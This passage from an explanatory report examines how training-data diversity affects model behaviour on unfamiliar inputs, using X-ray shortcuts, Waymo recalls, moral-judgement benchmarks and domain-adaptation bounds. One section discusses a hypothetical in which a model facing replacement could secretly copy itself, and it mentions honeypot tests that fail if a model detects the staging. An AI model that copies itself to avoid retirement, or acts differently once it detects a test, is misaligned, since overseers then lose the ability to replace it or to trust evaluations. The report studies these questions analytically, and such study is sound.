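Their explanation is that the hospital becomes a shortcut, as in Geirhos and colleagues' pneumonia example. When the data comes from two hospitals with different rates of disease, a model can use traces of where each image was taken to help predict the disease. In data from a single hospital, these traces cannot help because they are much the same in every image.

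Even a model that combines what the lungs show with which hospital took the X-ray can harm patients. Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 X-rays, 500 of them from patients with pneumonia, and hospital B supplies another 1,000, only 50 of them from patients with pneumonia. Suppose also that a faint shadow is five times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. At A, the odds of pneumonia before looking at the lungs are even, so the shadow raises them to 5 to 1, or 83%. At B, they start at 1 to 19, so the shadow raises them only to 5 to 19, or 21%. A model trained on both hospitals' images will therefore classify the shadow as pneumonia at A and as healthy at B, while a model trained only on A's images would have classified it as pneumonia at both. Adding B's data harms patients at B who have pneumonia and a faint shadow, because the model now misses their disease.

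The model trained on both minimises average error, the usual measure, by answering "healthy" for B's patients with that shadow, because about four in five of them are healthy. The harm falls on the marginal cases in this data, the 50 patients with pneumonia at B.

Balancing the data can remove the shortcut. The developer could delete 900 of B's healthy images, leaving 50 healthy images and 50 showing pneumonia, or find 900 more pneumonia patients at B. Deleting the images discards nine tenths of B's data, and a hospital where pneumonia is rare may need years to find that many patients. Compton and colleagues found that balancing improved results in some cases but not in others.

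These were training experiments on hospital data, so the harm can be attributed to the added data, unlike in the sepsis comparison. The results are evidence against adding another domain without checking which cases it contributes, but not against adding the rare combinations, which in this example would be pneumonia patients from B.

### School buses and closed lanes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Since late 2025 it has recalled its cars over their behaviour around stopped school buses, flooded roads and closed freeway lanes, all of which are uncommon in everyday driving. Such recalls are usually software updates. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, publishes the recall reports, but Waymo writes them, so the causes they give are Waymo's own account.

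American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced its cars' violations of this rule to an August 2025 software release that changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on.

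By Waymo's account, the behaviour appeared only with the new release. The buses were the same as before, so although the scene was unusual, a change in the inputs did not cause these failures. Waymo's fix stopped the software from prioritising moving out of the way over staying in place for a school bus, and came with other improvements to behaviour around school buses. The update had reached all 3,067 cars by November 17, 2025. Waymo did not mention new training data.

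The violations continued on January 12, 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote human assistant to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The *Trust Meter* specification recommends sending unfamiliar cases to a human reviewer, but in this case the car did so and the reviewer gave the wrong answer.

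Waymo eventually collected additional data on the Austin school district's buses in December 2025, apparently to improve how its cars recognise bus signals, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that the data covered different lighting patterns and conditions, according to The Verge (2026). The developers in the wheelchair story seem to have lacked this variety of contexts within a rare category.

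In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's 2025 software fix for school-bus violations had been adequate, because most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). It is unclear whether the new data helped. The timing is consistent with that, but other software changes or better answers from remote assistants could also explain the lack of citations, and schools were closed for part of that period.

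The freeway failures look more like a problem of unfamiliar inputs. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo listed thirteen occasions in April and May 2026 when its cars drove into construction zones. In Phoenix, six cars drove past ramp closure signs that they did not recognise. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo attributed the Bay Area cases to a failure to recognise the construction zone, to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or to both.

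Waymo updated its software to recognise construction zones better, change the software's priorities and slow the car when it might be in a zone. It also made operational changes to identify planned closures better. It did not say whether the better recognition came from more data. Varied footage of construction zones could plausibly correct failures to recognise them. It would do less for a car that recognises a zone and enters it anyway, unless the software learns its priorities from the same footage.

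Waymo resumed freeway service in late June. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that its cars were involved in eleven more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to overtake a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across every lane to hold back traffic. California banned the cars from its freeways, Waymo withdrew them from freeways nationwide, and by the end of November it was still working on a remedy.

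Waymo dealt with floods in a similar way. In April 2026 one of its cars detected flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if there was a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, while it developed a final remedy. Since the car had detected the water, it is unclear whether more pictures of floods in the training data would have helped.

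Taking cars off freeways and away from likely floods limits the situations they meet, whereas diversifying the training data is meant to widen the range they can handle. Limiting situations works quickly if the developer can predict where unfamiliar inputs will occur. Forecasts give some warning of floods, but a police roadblock can appear on any freeway, which may be why the interim remedy was to avoid freeways altogether. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, expects developers to solve such situations one at a time, as the cars encounter them. The system would then gain experience of each kind of marginal case only after that kind had caused a failure.

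### Long conversations with chatbots

A long conversation can be an unfamiliar input for a chatbot even when none of the requests are unusual. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote, in *Helping people when they need it most*, that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it may give an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI did not publish a figure for the decline.

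If most of the examples in alignment training are short, a conversation of several hundred messages is out of distribution in length, and the natural remedy would be to add long conversations to the training data. But failures would be more common in long conversations even if safeguards didn't weaken, because long conversations contain more replies that can go wrong. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of breaking the rules, the chance of at least one bad reply is about 1% in a conversation with 10 replies and nearly 10% in one with 100. Showing that safeguards weaken requires comparing the failure rates of early and late replies to similar messages. The messages need to be similar because people who talk to a chatbot for hours may raise different subjects from people who ask it one question.

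OpenAI reported progress that October in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in longer conversations, on difficult scenarios chosen because models were likely to fail them. OpenAI had trained the model with help from mental health clinicians, and had also begun to send some sensitive conversations to safer models and remind users to take breaks. The test evaluated the models, so it provides little evidence of how much the other measures helped users. It also doesn't separate the effect of longer training examples, if OpenAI used them, from that of better examples of any length.

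### How failures get into the record

Media reports prompted NHTSA's first school-bus investigation, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025). Many of the later cases came from Austin, where the school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (School Transportation News). In a district without cameras, the same violation would probably go unrecorded unless a witness reported it, so the recorded failures partly reflect where the cameras are. For this reason, Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the known cases are a small part of the total.

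Counts of incidents differ even for the same cars. Waymo's recall report mentions 12 citations related to the fault, the last on November 14, 2025. Ten days later, NHTSA official Tanya Topka wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The Texas Tribune reported that the district had issued 25 tickets by March 2026. From these figures, most of Austin's cases seem to have occurred before the fix or within days of it, while NHTSA found that most of its cases came after. NHTSA probably counted many incidents that Austin never ticketed, but outsiders cannot check because, as Bot Mutiny points out, NHTSA's total is not public.

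We also don't know how often these systems met similar situations without failing. Waymo's 25 violations in Austin would be a failure rate of 2.5% if its cars had met 1,000 stopped school buses there, and 0.025% if they had met 100,000. Without the number of encounters, we can't tell whether the cars do worse around school buses than human drivers, several of whom also passed the bus on January 12. It is also hard to tell whether a fix has worked, because incidents can rise when a company runs more cars. Waymo's flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles in May 2026, and its November recalls covered 4,488.

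The sepsis study is much stronger in this respect because it includes the patients for whom the alarm did not go off, so it can give rates and compare two models on the same people. But it counts a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered cultures and gave antibiotics, so a case that both the staff and the model missed would not appear among the model's errors.

Waymo's record has the same weakness as the wheelchair test because several things changed at once. The November 2025 update changed the car's priorities and included other improvements, and the company collected new data on buses weeks later, so the record cannot show what effect the data had.

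## Tests of moral judgement on unfamiliar cases

A researcher can change one detail of a written case, keep the rest and ask the model again, which is not possible with a deployed system. Such tests suit models built to judge descriptions of acts, and they also work on general language models, which will judge almost any story.

### Delphi

Delphi is a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021. Users described an act and Delphi returned a moral judgement. For example, it rated "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe training it on about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. These came from existing datasets in which paid online workers had judged situations, many of them taken from Reddit. The researchers also added rephrased copies, such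 as questions and other verb forms, so that Delphi would depend less on wording.

Human raters accepted 92.8% of Delphi's answers to held-out examples, and 82.8% of answers from GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, when its prompt included 30 examples. A program also compared the models' labels with the crowd workers'. By that measure, GPT-3 scored 60.2% without examples. With them, it averaged about 76% over the two question formats, while Delphi averaged about 96%. Thirty examples are too few to teach much about morality, so GPT-3 probably lost many points without them because its prompt didn't show what kind of answer the test required.

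The held-out examples came from the same collection as the training examples. To test Delphi on less familiar cases, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations, each a simple act with context added or changed. Delphi disapproved of mowing the lawn late at night, but not "if you live in the middle of nowhere". It got 88.7% right, against 75.4% for GPT-3 with three examples and 72.6% with thirty. GPT-3 tended to stick to its default verdict as the context grew more complex. The situations were new combinations of familiar things, such as lawns, neighbours and phone calls, so the shift from the training data was fairly mild.

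Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) published the project in a journal three years later, as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They report that added context always moved Delphi's judgement in the same direction as people's, but agreement fell to 74.5% when the size of the change also had to match. They also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced. Without examples, these scored 79.4% and 79.5% on the held-out judgements, well below Delphi. But Delphi had trained on more than a million labels from the same sources as the test, so it was better prepared than the GPT models to predict those crowd workers' answers.

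### Bare acts and acts in context

One of the Delphi experiments compared varied data with a larger amount of simpler data. Jiang and colleagues trained one copy of a model on about 97,000 bare acts, such as "speaking", and another on a random sample of about 14,000 examples that also included acts in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". They report that the model trained on the smaller, mixed sample was more accurate, at 89.7% against 87.1%.

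Variety of contexts therefore helped more than quantity in this experiment. But the test examples came from the same collection, and bare acts make up only about 7% of it, so the mixed sample resembled the test, unlike the bare acts. The experiment supports collecting the kinds of case a model will be given, but it does not show whether variety helps with kinds that appear in neither the training data nor the test.

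### Where Delphi failed

Delphi labelled performing genocide as wrong, but as acceptable "if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues noticed that innocuous phrases that usually accompany good acts could reverse the model's verdict on a terrible one. The model seems to have relied on a shortcut. Creating jobs is a good sign in everyday situations, and hardly anyone writes about genocide that creates jobs, just as few photographs show cows on sand, so the training data had little to teach the model to treat the phrase differently there.

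Other errors have no obvious explanation. Delphi called torturing a cat "in secret" cruel but found it okay "if others don't see it", although the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. It rated drum practice as acceptable at 12:15 pm and rude at 12:30. It judged killing a bear or a cute bear to be wrong, but made a mistake about an ugly bear. Its answers about customs were not always right either. It correctly called a kiss on the cheek normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people consider it unclean.

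According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors to the website also found it easy to get racist, sexist or pro-genocidal verdicts, and within days the site carried a disclaimer. People trying to embarrass a model ask questions that a dataset of everyday situations is unlikely to contain.

The researchers then chose 78,131 of the public's questions from the website, many of them about race, gender or other social identities, and asked crowd workers to correct Delphi's answers. They trained a new model, Delphi+, on the old data and these corrections. To compare the two models, they combined 38 human rights with 213 social identities in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Of about 8,000 statements, Delphi failed to affirm the right in roughly 105 (1.30%) and Delphi+ in roughly 55 (0.68%). For identities defined by wealth or class, the failure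 rate fell from 6.1% to 2.0%. Accuracy on the ordinary held-out examples stayed about the same.

This is modest evidence that adding missing cases helps. The new training data and the test both concerned social identities, so the improvement may not extend to other weak spots, such as handling two phrasings of the same act. The researchers also did not train a comparison model on 78,131 ordinary situations, so the effect of the chosen cases cannot be separated from the effect of more data. They could collect these queries only because people had already asked them, much as Waymo collected footage of Austin's school buses after its cars had passed them.

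### Whether diverse judgements can add up to one verdict

Jiang and colleagues wanted moral data to cover many kinds of situation and to come from many kinds of people. They argue that people have not agreed on general principles of morality and that scientists should not build in their own. They propose that systems learn from examples instead, following a procedure that the philosopher John Rawls described in 1951. Rawls imagined collecting many people's judgements of many cases and looking for shared patterns, to filter out individual quirks. Prejudices that most of the judges share would remain, so Jiang and colleagues also want general principles of justice to constrain the result.

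Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, doubted that Delphi's training data was diverse in the sense that mattered. They distinguish diversity of moral views, of people's backgrounds and of texts. Delphi's source texts varied to some extent, but all the sources relied partly on Reddit, whose users tend to be younger and more often male than the general population. In the source datasets that described their crowd workers, most workers were white Americans. Nobody seems to have asked the workers about their moral views, so it was unknown how much those views differed. The journal version of the Delphi paper concedes much of this, describing the crowd workers as primarily educated, white and American, and presenting Delphi as a predictor of such people's judgements.

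*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the critique, argues that collecting judgements from a more varied crowd would not settle the matter. People surveyed for their opinions can be expected to disagree, but a model that returns one verdict cannot preserve the disagreement. Suppose 60% of people find an act acceptable and 40% find it wrong. A model that minimises its average error will answer "acceptable" every time. If the developer recruits more people who find the act wrong, the answer stays the same until they outnumber the others, and then it changes to "wrong".

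Talat and colleagues compare averaging people's moral judgements with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Averaging works there because the ox has an actual weight to estimate. A majority's moral view may simply be a prejudice, and they give the example of hostility to Roma people in parts of Europe.

Jiang and colleagues reply that moral philosophers also start with conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles, so inconsistent inputs are no objection to the method in principle. That seems right, but Delphi lacks the process philosophers use to reach consistency. A philosopher who finds two judgements in conflict looks for a reason to give one up, whereas Delphi's training only fits the labels as closely as it can. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi does not resolve inconsistencies in the way philosophical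 theories require.

Some of the disagreement disappears if the model has more information. Whether a kiss on the cheek is rude depends on the country, and a model given the words "in Vietnam" can learn a different answer for that country. Adding language to the census records improved Namkoong's income predictions in the same way. When people in the same country disagree about the same facts, there is no further input to add. The model would have to output how opinion is divided, which Jiang and colleagues list as future work.

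Talat and colleagues ask how anyone could determine what a representative sample of all morally significant situations would look like. Without an answer, a developer can add more varied situations but cannot tell how much of the range is still missing.

### The same dilemma told in different ways

Later tests mostly use general language models. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), the largest of the recent tests, started with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. All the posts were from the first three months of 2025, to limit overlap with the models' training data. The models had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict.

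Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in eleven ways:

- Three surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant one.
- Two changes of viewpoint retold the story without the forum's jargon, once in the first person and once in the third, with the narrator as "the main person".
- Six persuasive additions inserted a remark such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

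Two reviewers checked a sample of 100 rewrites and agreed that all 100 kept the central conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged each rewrite in the full set once, which produced 129,156 judgements. By the time the study appeared, all four developers had released newer models.

Surface edits to the dilemmas changed 7.5% of the models' verdicts. This is about what chance would produce, since verdicts varied on 4% to 13% of dilemmas when the models judged the same text three times. Changing the viewpoint altered 24.3% of verdicts. In 37.9% of dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after the surface edits but changed when the viewpoint did.

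If a model's verdict changes with grammatical person, it depends on something other than what happened. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that a colloquial confession and a formal third-person account may lie in very different parts of the training distribution, even if they contain the same moral facts. The moral content of the rewrites was ordinary, so any distribution shift was in the form of the story. However, the viewpoint rewrites also removed the forum's jargon, and the researchers adapted the evaluation prompt to each format, so some of the changes in verdict may come from those differences.

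Rewrites changed verdicts most often in ambiguous dilemmas. The less consistent a model's verdicts were across repeated runs on the original dilemma, the more often rewrites changed them, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.71 depending on the model. To see why, suppose a model blames the narrator 55% of the time in a close dilemma and 95% of the time in a clear one, and otherwise blames the other party. A rewrite that lowers both figures by ten points, to 45% and 85%, changes the more likely verdict only in the close dilemma.

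Chance adds to the difference, because the study compared the most common of three verdicts on the original with a single verdict on each rewrite. With this method, a rewrite that had no effect would still appear to flip the verdict 49% of the time in the close dilemma and 6% in the clear one. Chance cannot explain the whole effect of viewpoint, though, because it would have raised the figure for surface edits just as much. Verdicts changed most often in dilemmas where the model had blamed no one, probably because that verdict depends on a balance that a small cue can tip.

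The persuasive additions are harder to interpret. Models blamed the narrator more when the narrator admitted reacting this way before, which is arguably a sensible response to new evidence. They also often blamed the narrator more when the narrator tried to justify their own behaviour.

How the researchers asked for the verdict affected it even more than how the story was told. In a smaller experiment with 1,200 cases, they asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt, or gave no instructions. A model gave the same verdict under all three arrangements only 35.7% of the time. Published scores for moral judgement usually come from one arrangement, so they may depend on the arrangement as much as on the model.

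Training on several tellings of each story, all with the same label, might well reduce the effect of viewpoint by weakening the link between how a story is told and the verdict. The study did not train any models, so this is a guess. In close dilemmas, extra tellings could make a model's verdicts more consistent, but not correct if people disagree about the correct verdict.

### One style of reasoning for every dilemma

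A model could also treat unlike cases too much alike. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the case of Heinz, who could save his dying wife by stealing a drug. Other language models scored the answers on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale, which runs from avoiding punishment at stage 1 to universal ethical principles at stage 6.

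The models scored at stage 5 or 6 in 86% of their answers, whereas about 20% of people's reasoning falls in those stages. About half of people's reasoning falls at stage 4, which is based on rules and social order. The average score hardly varied between dilemmas, from 5.28 for a case of stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues suspect that alignment training has taught models to sound like mature moral reasoners without teaching them to reason that way.

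The scores don't establish the paper's claim that the answers were logically indistinguishable. A person who argues from principle about both the Heinz dilemma and the trolley problem would also get the same score twice, even if the principles and conclusions were quite different. The scores therefore show only a uniform style. The dilemmas are also among the most discussed in ethics, and the models were probably trained on many essays about them, so a polished style on these cases gives little indication of how the same models would handle an unfamiliar one.

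Some models also gave higher-stage reasons for choices that the scorers placed at a lower stage. The gap was widest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and narrowest for DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen3 model, both trained to reason at length. Across all thirteen models, however, reasons and choices were fairly closely associated. Kohlberg's stages also classify reasons rather than choices. Someone can defend either choice in the Heinz case with reasons from almost any stage, so a mismatch between the two scores is weaker evidence of incoherence than it seems.

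The sample included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.1, all since superseded. Kasat and colleagues also cite a more encouraging experiment by An and Du (2025), who found that reinforcement learning on structured examples of moral reasoning can improve performance beyond the training distribution.

### Knowing the considerations and using them

The strongest case for the models comes from a dispute over MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark of moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, philosophers wrote a rubric listing 10 to 30 points that a good analysis should cover, and an automated judge checked models' answers against it. Leading models covered only about 60% to 75%. Zhu and Lazar (*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, 2026) argue that the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had to list considerations while the models had to write an essay. So they asked models to write rubrics too,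 and measured how much of the philosophers' content these included.

| Model | Philosophers' rubric covered by the model's own rubric | Score of the model's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

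The top three models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' considerations on a sample of 100 dilemmas, which is good evidence that they could identify what was morally relevant. All three were leading models at the time, but newer ones have since overtaken them.

However, the small models did almost as well as the large ones at writing rubrics, trailing by 3 points on average, compared with 15 points at writing essays. If a model with three billion parameters can list four fifths of what a philosopher lists, listing is probably the easy part. The method also favours long lists, because the judge looks for each of the philosophers' points and does not penalise irrelevant ones. Zhu and Lazar accept that rubrics show what a model knows, and that an essay also requires it to organise that knowledge into a reasonable answer.

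Zhu and Lazar have a stronger argument about the essays. By MoReBench's own standards, 44% of the philosophers' rubrics were not general enough. When Zhu and Lazar rewrote those rubrics to meet the standards, the models' essay scores rose by an average of 18.4 points. Much of the models' apparent weakness on the essays therefore came from the rubrics.

Both results concern dilemmas already presented as dilemmas. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the tests mainly measured whether models could match human judgements on carefully curated scenarios. Whoever writes such a scenario has usually picked out the relevant facts, which a model has to find for itself in less tidy cases.

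According to Zhu and Lazar, Kilov and colleagues (2025) found that models' moral reasoning was as good as people's or better under favourable conditions, but that morally irrelevant factors could shift the models' judgements in ways that are hard to defend. Zhu and Lazar also cite Shaw and colleagues (2026), who found that incidental emotional details shifted judgements by more than 30%, even when the right answer was fairly clear. Ambiguity is evidently not the only source of instability. A model can identify every consideration in a rubric and still give weight to irrelevant details.

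### From written answers to conduct

In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) dispute, for agents, the common view that a good score on written dilemmas is a sign that a model will behave well. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that feeds the model information and turns its outputs into actions, such as sending an email or running a program.

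Using a questionnaire to predict how a language model will act as an agent assumes that its answers about a situation match what it would do there, and that its behaviour in the tested situations carries over to those it will meet in use. Questionnaires about extraversion rest on similar assumptions, which psychologists check by seeing whether people with high scores behave in extraverted ways, but few tests of language models include such a check.

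Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate the difference between answering a questionnaire and acting as an agent with a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire, the model reads that its developer will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must say whether it would. An agent in the same position might receive a chat about lunch, a cheerful email about an upgrade, a fire safety policy and a list of files. It would have to work out for itself that the email concerns its own replacement and that it faces a moral choice, and it could respond with any action its tools allow instead of a yes or no. It also acts repeatedly, so each step changes what it sees next, and the scaffold structures its planning in ways that a single question does not.

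The agentic setting is out of distribution for the questionnaire because it differs in form, length and available actions. This is a serious concern because retelling a dilemma neutrally instead of as a first-person post changed about a quarter of verdicts, and a stream of emails and files is a much larger change of form. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people also made different choices when they met a dilemma in virtual reality than when they read it as text.

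Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that their argument is preliminary and that whether a model's answers match its conduct is still an open empirical question. The answers can at least measure how well a model predicts people's moral judgements, which is all that Delphi's score measured. Bad answers are probably more informative than good ones, since a model that fails to recognise a wrong in a plain description is unlikely to recognise it in a pile of emails. Good answers show that a model has the relevant knowledge, but not whether it would notice when to use that knowledge or act on it.

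Alignment training on good advice about ethical dilemmas may teach a model to advise well without teaching it to act well. Honeypot evaluations, which give a model a staged opportunity to misbehave, come closer to measuring conduct, as long as the model does not detect the staging.

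## What theory says varied data can and cannot guarantee

A theorem can cover every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has collected, while a test only measures how a model does on the cases someone chose. Several theorems support the use of varied training data, but they all assume some link between the training data and later inputs, and a developer often cannot check whether that link holds.

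### Why a guarantee needs an assumption

Without such a link, no amount of data is enough, as *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves with a short argument. Suppose there are infinitely many possible inputs, the right answer to each is yes or no, and any of three different rules could be the correct one. With only two answers, at least two of the rules must agree on each input. There are only three pairs of rules, so at least one pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. Suppose all the training examples, however many there are, come from those inputs. The examples look the same whichever of the two rules is correct, so training produces the same model in both cases, and in at least one of them the model is wrong somewhere.

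Using a simpler type of model does not avoid the problem, because the argument needs only three candidate rules. Accepting a few errors doesn't avoid it either, because Yang and colleagues show that there is some error rate for which no fixed number of examples can guarantee a lower one if nothing restricts which inputs the examples cover.

Guarantees become possible once someone specifies how training inputs relate to later ones. Later inputs may be longer, for example, and a model that adds five-digit numbers perfectly in training may fail on six-digit numbers. Yang and colleagues cite a result by Chen, Ma and Li (2025) about rules that a simple machine can carry out by reading a string one symbol at a time. If the machine has at most q internal states, the answers for all strings of up to 2q − 2 symbols are enough to identify the rule for strings of any length. With ten states and a two-letter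 alphabet, that means 524,286 strings.

This guarantee covers only longer strings. A bound for one kind of shift, such as from short inputs to long ones, does not apply to another, such as from easy theorems to hard ones. Evidence that a model handles one shift well is therefore only weak evidence that it will handle others.

### A bound on error in a new domain

The best-known bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to a model that learns in one domain and then works in another:

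error in the new domain ≤ error in the training domain + distance between the domains + λ

A further term allows for estimating the distance from a limited sample, and shrinks as the sample grows.

An ordinary held-out test measures the error in the training domain. The distance between the domains depends on the type of model. Two models of that type may disagree with each other more often in one domain than in the other, and the distance is the largest such difference in disagreement rate across all pairs. A developer can estimate it without labels by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. The better the classifier does, the larger the distance.

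The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on the two domains that any single model of that type could achieve. A developer without labels from the new domain cannot measure it.

The proof compares the trained model with the best joint model, the one with the lowest combined error across both domains. Wherever the trained model errs in the new domain, either the best joint model errs too or the two models disagree. The rate at which they disagree can be higher in the new domain than in the training domain, but by no more than the distance between the domains. In the training domain, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and the distance gives the bound.

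*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter that is trained on a work mailbox and then used on a personal one. Suppose the filter misjudges 3% of work email. Suppose also that the two filters whose rate of disagreement changes most between the mailboxes disagree on 5% of work email and 25% of personal email, so the distance is 20 percentage points. If the filter with the lowest combined error misjudges 2% of work email and 4% of personal email, λ is the sum, 6%. The filter trained on work email then misjudges at most 3 + 20 + 6 = 29% of personal email.

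Varied data can reduce the distance. If the training data includes other people's personal email, filters that disagree about personal email will also disagree more often on the training data, which brings the distance down. Mismatched photographs also reduce it in the cow and camel example. Adding more work email does not change the distance.

Varied inputs reduce λ much less when the same input has different correct answers in the two domains, as in Namkoong's census records. Redko and colleagues stress that bringing the domains closer may not be enough when no model does well in both.

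Data from elsewhere can even weaken the guarantee. Ben-David and colleagues also analysed training on a mixture of examples from both domains. In their analysis, the best mixture leaves out the original domain once there are V/A² labelled examples from the new one. Here V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of the given type can label in every possible way, and A is roughly the distance plus λ. For a filter with a VC dimension of 1,000 and an A of 0.26, from the figures above, the threshold is 1,000/0.26², or about 14,800 personal emails. Beyond that, the mismatch introduced by work email outweighs the information it adds. Compton and colleagues' X-ray experiments showed a different kind of harm, in which models used the source of the data as a shortcut.

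The bound is an upper limit on the error, and the actual error may be far lower. *Generalizing to any diverse distribution* (Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues, 2024) cites an empirical study by Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, who concluded that this theory was not much use for predicting how well models generalize in practice. The bound is more useful for showing what could go wrong than for choosing between two datasets.

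### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Developers often have labels for the training domain but only unlabelled inputs from the new one. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked which assumptions would let them succeed anyway. The paper considers three:

- The inputs in the two domains are close, in the sense of the distance above.
- Some model of the chosen type does well in both domains.
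- Each input has the same right answer in both domains, an assumption called covariate shift.

The covariate shift assumption does not guarantee good performance on unfamiliar inputs, even together with one of the other two assumptions. A model that recognises chairs in both photographs and paintings may exist, but training on photographs might not find it, because many other models do equally well on photographs and fail on paintings.

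Adapting to a new domain can also require too many examples. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples required grows without limit as the domain gets larger. But they also find that in some settings most of these can be unlabelled inputs from the new domain, which often cost much less than labelled ones. For a driving system, that would mean recording many unusual intersections and labelling only some of the footage.

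### Evenly spread training data

The bound above applies to one particular new domain, but developers preparing for unforeseen situations don't know which domain they will face. Loukas and colleagues instead look for a model that does well on every sufficiently spread-out test distribution.

They start with a domain, which is the whole range of inputs that might matter. Requiring a correct answer on every input in the domain is unachievable, because a model would have to see them all. Measuring average error on the training distribution is too lenient, because a model can fail completely on rare inputs. As a compromise, they use distributionally diverse risk, which is the highest average error a model has on any test distribution whose entropy is within γ of the maximum.

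Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and is highest when every part of the domain is equally likely. γ limits how far a test distribution may depart from that even spread. At γ = 0, only the even distribution qualifies. A distribution spread evenly over half the domain qualifies once γ reaches 0.69, and one spread evenly over a hundredth of it once γ reaches 4.6. As γ grows without limit, the test distribution can concentrate on the single input where the model does worst.

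Loukas and colleagues prove that training on a uniform distribution minimises the worst-case distributionally diverse risk, for every γ. The worst case is the highest risk among all models with a given error rate, below 50%, on the training distribution, since the developer might end up with any of them. The result assumes that the developer can reach the same error rate whichever distribution they train on.

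For example, suppose 99% of the training inputs come from one half of the domain and 1% from the other half. A model with a 1% training error could be wrong on the entire second half, so its error on evenly spread inputs could reach 50%. If the training inputs were evenly spread instead, a 1% error would mean the model is wrong on 1% of the domain.

The theorem gives some support to Treviranus's claim that valuing rare cases makes a system more robust. How much depends on the size of the guarantee. If r is the model's error on evenly spread inputs, its error on any test distribution within γ is at most the smaller of two numbers:

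min{ (γ + ln 2)/(−ln r), r + √(γ/2) }

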